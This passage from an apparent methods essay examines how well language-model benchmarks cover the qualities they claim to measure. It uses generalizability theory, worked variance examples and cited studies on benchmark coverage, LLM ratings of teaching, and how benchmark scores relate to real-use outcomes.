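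The check gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and a higher coefficient doesn't mean a smaller bias. Suppose the one-domain study in the invented example used only English, and the model-by-language interaction had a variance of .004. That variance would also appear as signal, so the reported coefficient would rise from .988 to .990, but the coefficient for all domains and languages would be .010 / .0202, or just under .50.

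## When measured dimensions can speak for unmeasured ones

Evaluators can measure the effect of a hidden facet by varying it, but they can't vary everything that people care about. Conclusions about untested domains therefore need an assumption about how those domains relate to the tested ones. Michael Kane gave such conclusions a formal basis in *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982).

Kane defines an attribute as the average over a target universe, which contains every observation that would count as evidence of it. A language model's helpfulness would be its average score over all the requests, languages, conversation lengths and judges that people have in mind when they call a model helpful. A benchmark estimates this average from a sample. Validity is how accurate the estimate is, and reliability is how well such estimates agree with each other. Kane treats the wider implications of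 a score, such as what it predicts about other attributes, as a separate property called import.

Defining the quality as an average also means that an analyst can calculate coverage, given enough assumptions about the target universe.

### How standardising a test can lower its validity

Standardising a test means holding its conditions at the same values for everyone. The table shows the effect on a 50-item test, using the invented variance components from the discussion of hidden facets: σ²(m) = .010, σ²(d) = .020, σ²(md) = .006, σ²(i) = .06 and σ²(mi) = .20. Reliability here is the correlation between scores on two tests built by the same procedure.

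| Procedure | Reliability | Coverage of all domains |
|---|---|---|
| Each model gets its own domain and items | .24 | .24 |
| All models get the same items, each from a different domain | .71 | .71 |
| All models get the same items, all from one domain | .80 | .50 |

Using the same domain for every model, rather than giving each its own, improves both figures because σ²(d) and σ²(i) drop out of the error.

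Compared with the mixed test, using one domain raises reliability from .71 to .80 and lowers coverage from .71 to .50. The mixed test averages the model-by-domain interaction over 50 domains, which almost eliminates it. In the single-domain test, the domain is a hidden facet, so the interaction counts as signal in the reliability (.016 / .020 = .80) but as error in the coverage (.010 / .020 = .50). Kane derived from the sampling model that this can happen, and Brennan describes the same "reliability-validity paradox" for tasks that are slight variations of one another.

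Drawing every item from a single domain hurts long tests the most. With 1,000 items, mixed domains would give .980 for both figures, whereas the earlier calculation for a single domain gave .988 and .617. An evaluator should therefore standardise conditions that mainly make a test easier or harder for every model, and sample widely from conditions that suit some models better than others.

### If the tested domains are a random draw

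Suppose the intended quality is a model's average over D domains, and a benchmark tests d of them, chosen at random. The quality Q and the score S are

Q = m + (average of md over the D intended domains)

S = m + (average of md over the d tested domains) + item error

Each tested domain's interaction appears in both, with weight 1/D in Q and 1/d in S. The d shared interactions therefore contribute d × (1/D) × (1/d) × σ²(md) = σ²(md)/D to the covariance between S and Q. The total covariance is σ²(m) + σ²(md)/D, which is also the variance of Q. Dividing the squared covariance by the two variances leaves

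coverage = [σ²(m) + σ²(md)/D] / [σ²(m) + σ²(md)/d + item error variance]

With D = 20, the same σ²(m) and σ²(md), and an item error variance of .0002 (1,000 items in total), testing six domains gives .0103 / .0112 = .92.

| Domains tested, out of 20 | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | .64 |
| 3 | .84 |
| 6 | .92 |
| 12 | .96 |
| 20 | .98 |

In this favourable case, a G study of the six tested domains estimates σ²(md), and the formula uses that estimate to predict how much the 14 missing domains matter.

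The coverage of .92 applies to the average of all 20 domains. The same score would share 86% of its variance with the average of the 14 untested domains, but only 56% with any single one of them, so a user who needs a model for one untested kind of work can't rely on the .92. The figure also doesn't apply among models of nearly equal strength, because if σ²(m) were .001 instead of .010, coverage would be .0013 / .0022 = .59.

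The random draw justifies assuming both that the interactions in the tested domains are typical in size and that the tested domains are as closely related to the untested ones as they are to each other. The second assumption is easier to overlook. In the example, universe scores in any two domains have a covariance of .010. Suppose this still holds for any two tested domains and any two untested ones, but the covariance between a tested and an untested domain is only .004. A G study of the six tested domains would produce the same components, so the evaluator would again report .92, although the true coverage would be .43.

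### If part of the quality is never measured

Without the random draw, the problem reduces to two parts. Let the quality be A + B, where the benchmark measures A without any error and nobody measures B. Both parts have variance v, and their correlation across models is r. The covariance between A and the quality is v + rv, and the variance of the quality is 2v + 2rv, so

coverage = [v(1 + r)]² / [v × 2v(1 + r)] = (1 + r) / 2

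The last column of the table gives the result if B has twice the standard deviation of A.

| r | Coverage, equal spread | Coverage, B varies twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| −.5 | .25 | .00 |
| 0 | .50 | .20 |
| .5 | .75 | .57 |
| .8 | .90 | .82 |

A negative r is possible. For example, if A is refusing dangerous requests and B is answering harmless ones, a generally cautious model will do well on A and badly on B.

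The generalizability coefficient is 1.00 in every row because A contains no error. Scores on A also contain no information about r, because any set of them could occur with scores on B that give an r of .8 or with others that give −.5.

The random-draw assumption avoids this problem because it lets us infer r from the correlations among tested domains. In the example with 20 domains, the average of the six tested domains would correlate at .93 with the average of the rest if the draw were random. With the weaker covariance of .004, the correlation would be .37.

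Like the correlations between benchmarks, r depends on the mix of models. One reason is that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is often a proxy for model size, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues. If r is .8 across models of all sizes and size accounts for three quarters of the covariance, r would fall to .5 among models of the same size, and coverage would fall from .90 to .75.

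### How benchmark builders choose domains

Benchmark builders rarely draw domains at random from a list of what they intend to measure. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of benchmarks with such a list. It covers 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Two human annotators checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was about 90%.

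The benchmark tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They included little of the work that people do on computers in other fields. Wang and colleagues classified 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management and 0.3% involved law. The skills tested were mostly getting information and working with computers, and rarely dealing with other people.

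The number of tasks in a benchmark was a poor indicator of its breadth. WebShop, a simulated online store, has 12,251 tasks but covers only 8.7% of O*NET's job domains and 12.2% of its skills. GDPval, a set of professional tasks written by experts in each occupation, has 220 tasks and covers 47.8% of the domains and 58.5% of the skills.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since the popular domains have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. This is their interpretation, as they did not ask the benchmark builders. It is consistent with Bean and colleagues' review of language model benchmarks, in which 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key and 40.7% used only that method. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

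The availability of data also affects what benchmarks cover. In the same review, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones. A benchmark that reuses data is likely to miss whatever the earlier one left out, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is complete. Cost also limits coverage. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, reports that tasks resembling a full professional assignment usually cost more to build and verify.

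Safety benchmarks also concentrate on a few topics. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the questions relevant to the regulation, 61.6% concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so the collection can't support even a rough estimate of σ²(md) for these three capabilities.

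Choosing domains by difficulty distorts the level of scores more than the ranking of models. Benchmark builders look for tasks that current models fail, and they retire benchmarks on which every model does well. Leaving out a domain where all models score 99% hardly affects the ranking, because the models don't differ there. But an average over hard domains understates how well models do on everyday work.

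The coverage formula can still hold when domains aren't chosen at random. If ease of scoring were unrelated to which models do well, easily scored domains would represent the others as well as a random sample would. But the two are probably related, because answers that a program can check are useful for training as well as testing. A developer that relies heavily on such training may improve its models mostly in the domains that benchmarks include. The example's covariance of .004 would then be more realistic than .010, though by how much is unknown.

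### When developers optimise for the measured part

Once developers use a benchmark as a target, r can change. Suppose A and B each have a variance of .010 and correlate at .8. Developers then put different amounts of effort into raising their scores on A, which adds .010 of variance, unrelated to anything else, to those scores.

| What the extra effort does | Correlation between scores on A and B | Coverage |
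|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | .80 | .90 |
| Improves A, leaves B unchanged | .57 | .85 |
| Improves A, makes B worse by the same amount | −.10 | .45 |
| Raises scores on A without improving the model | .57 | .45 |

With an item error variance of .0002, the generalizability coefficient would rise from .980 to .990 in all three cases of extra effort, because the scores on A are more spread out. A leaderboard could therefore become more reliable while losing half its coverage.

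Singh and colleagues, as cited by Messing, found that training on data from Chatbot Arena could raise performance on that kind of data by up to 112% without matching gains on other benchmarks. This finding doesn't show whether the models became better at the kind of conversation Arena users have, or only at winning their votes. In the invented example, coverage is .85 or .45 depending on which is true.

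Training for a measured domain can also help in unmeasured ones. Wang and colleagues point out that software is useful in many kinds of work, so better programming could speed up progress in domains that benchmarks neglect. This would raise r if the developers with the best programming models also made the most progress in those domains. In either case, a correlation estimated from last year's models may not apply to models whose developers have since changed what they train for.

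### Leaving out one domain at a time

Evaluators can partly test the random-draw assumption with data they already have. They leave out one tested domain, predict the models' results there from the remaining domains, and repeat this for each domain. If the predictions for a domain are poor, σ²(md) isn't the same everywhere, and a benchmark without that domain would have misled evaluators about how the models perform there.

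When studies hide some known scores and predict them from the rest, the predictions are usually accurate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They described each model by only two numbers and recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. They also used a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict the rest of its published scores, with a median error of 3.93 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar error of about 6 points out of 100 across 54 measures of agents' performance, although some benchmarks were hard to predict from the others.

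These results are weaker evidence about untested domains than they may seem, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid individual scores rather than whole domains. Every benchmark in their data had results from at least eight models for the method to learn from, whereas an untested domain has none. They also found predictions more reliable when the data included similar benchmarks, which may not exist for an untested domain.

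Predicting a score to within a few points is also easier than predicting a ranking. The predicted scores preserved 92.1% of the pairwise orderings with a five-point margin on the true scores, but leading models are often closer than that. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves say that a benchmark is still needed when its scores can be inferred, partly because its results influence what developers try to improve. If developers stopped running a benchmark because its scores were predictable, they might neglect the skill it measures, and the scores might stop being predictable.

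The main limitation of the leave-one-out check is that the left-out domain came from the same selection process as the others. In the example with 20 domains, the average of five tested domains would correlate at about .74 with universe scores in the sixth, whether the covariance with untested domains is .010 or .004. But the six-domain score would correlate with a single untested domain at .75 in the first case and .30 in the second.

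Leaving out a whole class of domains is a harder test. An evaluator could use scores on benchmarks with an answer key to predict scores on all those graded by humans, or use single-turn tests to predict all multi-turn ones. Accurate predictions would make that particular selection rule less worrying, while the size of any errors would give a rough idea of how much the missing class would change the results. This test doesn't cover work that nobody has yet found a way to score.

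How closely benchmarks agree seems to depend on what they are meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by intended concept. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept. Safety benchmarks often correlated only weakly, even when they shared a concept. A model's standing on tested capabilities is therefore better evidence about its other capabilities than its standing on one safety benchmark is about the rest of safety. Desai and colleagues suggest that the weak correlations may partly reflect different definitions of the same safety concept, but a user who wants a generally safe model faces the same uncertainty either way.

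Even the strong correlations may not extend to other formats. To keep the study practical, Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that needed human scoring, involved several turns, weren't public or used non-Latin scripts. They found that benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks measuring the same concept. Some of the correlation among capability benchmarks may therefore come from shared formats, and that part would not carry over to the excluded kinds of test.

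### Sampling, theory and expert review

Measurement theorists have long disagreed about whether sampling is enough to establish validity. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), names two main threats to validity and considers both present in every test. In construct underrepresentation, a test is "too narrow and fails to include important dimensions or facets of the construct". In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores also consistently reflect something other than the construct, as when a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading skill.

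Neither underrepresentation nor irrelevant variance appears as error in an ordinary G study. The unmeasured B in the earlier example is underrepresented, and it has no variance component because it has no scores. Judges' shared preference for long answers produces irrelevant variance, which counts as universe-score variance.

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) is a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, and one of its measures is accuracy. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and they suggest that BBQ accuracy may measure reasoning instead of bias. Because it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, readers may learn less about the model's bias than the benchmark's name implies.

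Supporters of the sampling view treat many validity questions as questions about which universe to choose. *Clarifying the Scope of Generalizability Theory for Multifaceted Assessment*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, quotes Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser as writing in 1963 that in their theory "the theory of 'reliability' and the theory of 'validity' coalesce". If the universe of generalization is the intended quality itself, the generalizability coefficient also measures coverage.

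Jackson and colleagues tested a related claim with ratings of 214 managers from an assessment centre, where candidates do simulated work. Generalizability theory gave results comparable to those from confirmatory factor analysis, a method researchers often use to study validity. The team concludes that generalizability theory can also provide evidence about validity. But this evidence concerns how the parts of an assessment relate to each other. Both methods use the same ratings, so neither can reveal a quality the exercises didn't require.

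The sampling view works best when someone can list the target universe. A company that wants a model for its own office work can record the tasks its staff do in a year and draw a random sample. O*NET provides a similar list for the whole economy, from which Wang and colleagues extracted 5,806 task descriptions for 743 occupations that involve computer use. An evaluator who sampled occupations from this list at random would satisfy the random-draw assumption by design, at least for the kinds of work the list includes.

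There is no agreed list of dimensions for a quality such as reasoning or harmlessness. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Two evaluators using different definitions would get different rankings even if both sampled perfectly.

Messick holds that evaluators must first set the boundaries of a quality, using job analysis or a theory of what produces good performance, and that experts should judge whether the tasks represent it. That judgment affects which tasks a benchmark includes. Evaluators can defensibly choose either tasks that represent what people mostly do in a job or tasks that separate experts from beginners. A benchmark of typical legal work would contain many routine contracts, while a benchmark of legal expertise would contain a few difficult ones.

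Experts who review a benchmark may overlook the same areas as its builders, and their opinion that a task is relevant doesn't give a value for r. Specialists also mean different things by such a review. Fitzpatrick's *The Meaning of Content Validity* distinguishes six uses of "content validity", including how well the content samples a domain, how relevant it is, and how clearly the test maker has defined the domain. A benchmark can meet one of these requirements and fail another, as when every question in a medical benchmark is relevant but the set omits whole specialties.

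*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from these problems only that reliability is necessary but not sufficient. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. That is too strong for benchmarks whose r is unknown, because by the formula above their coverage could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A missing argument for validity is a reason not to rely on the score, but it doesn't show that the score is a poor guide.

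No analysis of variance can show whether a benchmark's items cover the intended quality, because that takes outside knowledge, such as a list of hazards or an expert review. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that includes profanity and slurs but no coded hate speech, which he writes will yield "precise but domain-incomplete estimates".

Messing also warns against reading too much into a small difference between categories of items. It may mean that the builder sampled too narrow a range of categories, or that models behave consistently across a wide range. The variance components look the same in both cases. He recommends matching the items to an established list for the field and reporting the gaps, comparing the items' topics, length and difficulty with those of real use, and stating next to the error bars that they don't account for missing content.

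## Checking scores against an outcome outside the benchmark

Leaving out one domain at a time only tests predictions about work that somebody has already scored. To estimate r, the correlation across models between the measured and unmeasured parts of a quality, an evaluator has to measure something new. The cheapest option is usually a test of the unmeasured part, such as a set of conversations to supplement a benchmark of single questions. An evaluator can also have experts assess work that the models did for real users, or record an outcome of using the models, such as how much pupils learned. Of these measures, outcomes are closest to what people care about but tend to be the noisiest.

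### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise in either measure makes a correlation too small. Random errors increase the variance of the scores and of the outcome, but they don't change the covariance if they are unrelated to each other and to the true values. The usual correction, an idea that *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) traces back at least to Spearman in 1904, removes the effect of the extra variance:

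corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

If a benchmark score correlates at .30 with an outcome across models, and the reliabilities are .9 for the score and .5 for the outcome, the correlation corrected for unreliability is .30 / √(.9 × .5) = .45.

Its square, .20, is the proportion of variance that the benchmark's universe score shares with a noise-free version of the outcome. If that outcome is the intended quality, .20 is the factor that a G study can't estimate. Coverage refers to the published score, which includes error, so it is .9 × .20 = .18.

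The correction can be badly wrong when the reliability estimates are poor. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied it to two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn, with reliabilities estimated from only two training runs. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible for a real correlation. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts such values back to 1 or −1, but this hides the evidence of a problem. The correction helps when the estimates are good. In a *Measured or Real?* simulation with 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from .105 to .048, but few outcome studies include even 20 models.

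An analyst can also use the wrong kind of reliability. If two experts assess the same work and share a preference, their agreement overstates the reliability of the outcome, which makes the corrected correlation too low. If the reliability in the example were really .3 instead of .5, the corrected correlation would be .58. Related errors make the corrected correlation too high. If one language model judges both the benchmark answers and the real work, its biases raise the observed correlation, and the correction increases it further.

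The correction doesn't make a small study more informative. With 16 models, a 95% interval around the observed .30 runs from −.23 to .69. Dividing by .67 widens it to between −.34 and just over 1, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, proposes a more conservative interval that also allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports the observed correlations, the reliabilities and the panel sizes beside the corrected values, so readers can judge how much of a result comes from the correction.

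### Ratings of teaching and what pupils learned

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim compared language models' ratings of teaching with both expert ratings and an outcome. The data come from a study of about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics teachers in four US school districts. Trained experts had watched videos of the lessons and scored short segments with two standard instruments. Hardy and Kim gave transcripts of such segments to 16 models, which rated seven dimensions of teaching, including behaviour management and how well the teacher dealt with pupils' errors. Each model received three families of prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and an instruction with extra details from the scoring guide.

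The outcome was each teacher's value-added measure, an estimate of how much more the teacher's pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict. Hardy and Kim took pairs of lessons and checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as the experts did, and in the same order as the learning gains. They summarised the results with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, a τ of −.2, for example, means that 40% of pairs are in the same order and 60% are in the opposite order.

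The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the experts. Their ratings of different dimensions also moved together more than the experts' did, as if each model's ratings all reflected one general impression of the lesson. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not track learning gains any better, and their ratings were often more negatively related to those gains. Versions of models that reason at length before answering did no better than ordinary versions.

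The table shows how the four dimensions in the main analysis relate to learning gains. The models' figures are averages adjusted for differences between schools, classes and tests. The experts' figures are unadjusted, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes.

| Dimension | Experts' τ with learning gains | Models' τ with learning gains |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | .07 | −.36 |
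| Instructional dialogue | .02 | −.14 |
| Precision of mathematical language | .12 | −.18 |
| Dealing with pupils' errors | .02 | −.23 |

Combining models made the results worse. Hardy and Kim weighted each model's rating by its score on a benchmark of knowledge about teaching. For dealing with pupils' errors, the median τ fell from about −.15 for single models to −.28 for the weighted groups. They also kept only the transcripts that all the models in a group rated the same, which lowered τ for behaviour management to below −.2.

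The correction for noise suggests why. Averaging removes the models' individual errors and keeps what their ratings have in common, so the combined rating is more reliable. If that shared part is negatively related to learning, a more reliable measure of it will be more negatively related. Averaging alone would produce about the observed drop if a single model's ratings had a reliability of about .29, because −.15 / √.29 is −.28. This is approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations and doesn't apply exactly to τ.

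### What the 15% includes

The abstract of *Knowledge without Wisdom* reports that the choice of model and prompt "only reliably accounts for 15%" of the misalignment error. Hardy and Kim defined this error as the squared difference between a model's rating and the teacher's learning gain, with both on a common scale. They then split its variance among dimensions, transcripts, models and prompts. The table groups the shares from their appendix. These shares are medians of Bayesian estimates, so they don't add up to exactly 100%.

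| Source of variation in the error | Share |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt and their combination | 11% |
| Interactions of model or prompt with the dimension | 7% |
| Interactions of model or prompt with the transcript | 35% |
| Dimension, transcript and their interaction | 14% |
| Residual | 24% |

The 15% lies between the first row and the sum of the first two rows, so it appears to cover effects that are consistent across transcripts. Switching models also changes which transcripts get a misleading rating, in ways a developer can't predict for new transcripts. Including these less predictable effects brings the total to about half, the figure the paper gives for all effects involving the model or prompt.

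Only the 14% of the error in the fourth row is common to all models and prompts, so not all of the other 85% is shared. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models' common training data explains much of the misalignment, but these percentages are weak evidence for that. The shared error becomes prominent only after averaging over models and prompts. With one model and one prompt, the generalizability coefficient of the error for a given transcript and dimension is about .08, calculated from the published components. Hardy and Kim report .66 with all 16 models and three prompt families.

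Noise in the outcome affects all these shares. Suppose a teacher's pupils made average progress, but the value-added measure happens to come out one unit too high. A model that correctly rates the lesson as average then has an error of 1, while a model that overrates it by one unit has an error of 0. With X for the rating and Y for the measured gain, the squared error is

(X − Y)² = X² − 2XY + Y²

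Noise in Y affects the last term, which is the same for every model, so it adds to the variance between transcripts. It also affects the middle term, which differs between models because they give different ratings, so the noise can also look like an interaction between model and transcript.

The gains also reflect a teacher's whole year, while each rating covers one dimension of a few minutes of teaching. Even a perfect judge would appear to make errors when a lesson was better than the teacher's average, or when a teacher explained things well but managed the class badly. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that they can't separate the models' shared error from measurement error of this kind.

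In their own checks, the percentages changed with the choices made in the analysis. When the analysis tracked whether a model rated too high or too low, the dimension accounted for a median of 3% of the variance with four dimensions and 29% with all seven. The share due to prompts has a median of 2%, but its interval is wide, from 0 to 46%, because there were only three families.

The negative relation to learning gains is better supported. Random noise in the outcome pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't usually reverse its sign. The average τ was negative on all seven dimensions, and −.16 overall (interval −.21 to −.11), after adjustment for schools, classes, tests and how typical each segment was of the teacher. The experts' ratings had a weak positive relation to the gains, so the gains seem to contain some information about what happens in a lesson.

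The agreement of 16 models is weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be. All of them were compared with the same outcomes and they tend to give similar ratings, so a chance pattern in those outcomes would affect them all. The study also covers only one subject and two grades, and the models read transcripts while the experts watched videos. It shows that simple prompts are an unsafe way to judge teaching from transcripts, even when several models agree. It doesn't measure the coverage of any benchmark, because it uses learning gains to compare lessons, not models.

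### Benchmark scores and results in use

To measure coverage, a study has to compare many models on both a benchmark and an outcome. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this. Its code editor extension showed programmers suggestions from two models while they worked. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes by accepting one of the two suggestions. The resulting ranking of ten models had rank correlations of .10, −.15 and −.10 with three coding benchmarks. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people also vote, was .48 overall and .62 for coding questions.

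Each comparison included only eight to ten models, all of them strong, so the correlations are weak evidence that the benchmarks had almost no coverage of what programmers preferred. With ten models, a correlation of .10 has an interval from about −.57 to .69, and one of .62 has an interval from about −.02 to .90, so the data can't establish that Chatbot Arena predicted those preferences better. The votes are also a limited outcome, because the median user took seven seconds to choose and an accepted suggestion may still have contained a bug.

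The table shows how precisely a study could estimate coverage if the observed correlation were .60 and the outcome had no noise. It treats the models as independent, which they often aren't.

| Models compared | 95% interval for the correlation | Corresponding coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −.85 to .99 | 0 to .98 |
| 10 | −.05 to .89 | 0 to .80 |
| 16 | .15 to .84 | .02 to .71 |
| 50 | .39 to .75 | .15 to .57 |
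| 100 | .46 to .71 | .21 to .51 |

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared benchmark scores with large numbers of human preferences, but for only four models, all from the Llama 2 Chat family. With four models, two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly, so a search through many benchmarks will probably find some that seem to predict human preferences perfectly. More human ratings per model would not reduce this risk.

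A study with few models can still show a large gap between benchmark scores and how well people do when using the models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, members of the public worked through medical scenarios with help from one of three models. The researchers also tested the models alone on 236 related questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark. GPT-4o scored higher on these questions than its users did on the scenarios in all 20 comparisons, Llama 3 in 19 and Command R+ in 17. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while its users scored below 20%.

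A high MedQA score therefore does not ensure that patients will get good advice from a model. The comparison shows a difference in the level of the scores, but three models are too few to show whether their ranking also changes. The two tests also used different questions. *ChatBench* (2025) avoided this problem by giving the same benchmark questions to models alone and to people working with them. It found that a model's accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it.

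In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with none. Experienced professionals graded the results on a scale up to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, work by the models alone improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged above 6. Work by people using the models stayed at about 4.3, whichever model they had. People working without a model averaged 3.5.

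The interval for the trend among people using models runs from −.33 to .27 points per tenfold increase, so it excludes an improvement as steep as that of the models alone. A benchmark that graded models on these same tasks would have ranked them by differences that largely disappeared when people used the models. But each model had only about 13 graded submissions, so its average has a standard error of roughly half a point. The averages are too noisy to rank the 13 models by how much they helped people, and correcting for the noise would require dividing by a reliability that might be close to zero.

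The choice of outcome matters too. Merali found that people finished tasks 8% faster for each year of progress in the models, so newer models may save time without improving the grade. But this analysis treats people without a model as if they had one from November 2022, so part of the 8% may come from having a model at all rather than a newer one. Among people with a model, the link between computing power and speed was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

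Even with enough models, a correlation between benchmark and outcome may mostly reflect model size. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this for tests of common sense by removing the effects of model size, model family and unrelated benchmarks before correlating the scores with other tasks. Those tasks are also tests, not outcomes in real use, but the same method would work for outcomes if data existed for enough models.

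### Late and incomplete outcomes

Such data are scarce because measuring outcomes takes time and money. A year's learning gains take a year to observe, and by then developers will have replaced the models with newer ones, so the result may not apply to current models. Adding models to an experiment also means either recruiting more people or assigning fewer to each model, and having fewer people makes the measured outcome for each model less reliable.

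Outcomes are also incomplete measures of what people want. Value-added measures reflect test results but not whether pupils came to like mathematics, and Merali's tasks took under an hour while many professional projects take days. The correction for noise does nothing about such gaps. If a benchmark's universe score has a correlation of a with the outcome, and the outcome has a correlation of b with the intended quality, the correlation between benchmark and quality can lie anywhere between

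ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] and ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With the corrected correlation of .45 from the first example and a b of .80, this range runs from −.18 to .89. Multiplying the two correlations gives .36, which is correct only if the benchmark and the quality have nothing in common beyond what the outcome measures. A second outcome with different gaps can narrow the range. For example, a study of tutoring systems could test pupils at the end of the year and again a year later, and record how many of them chose to continue with the subject.
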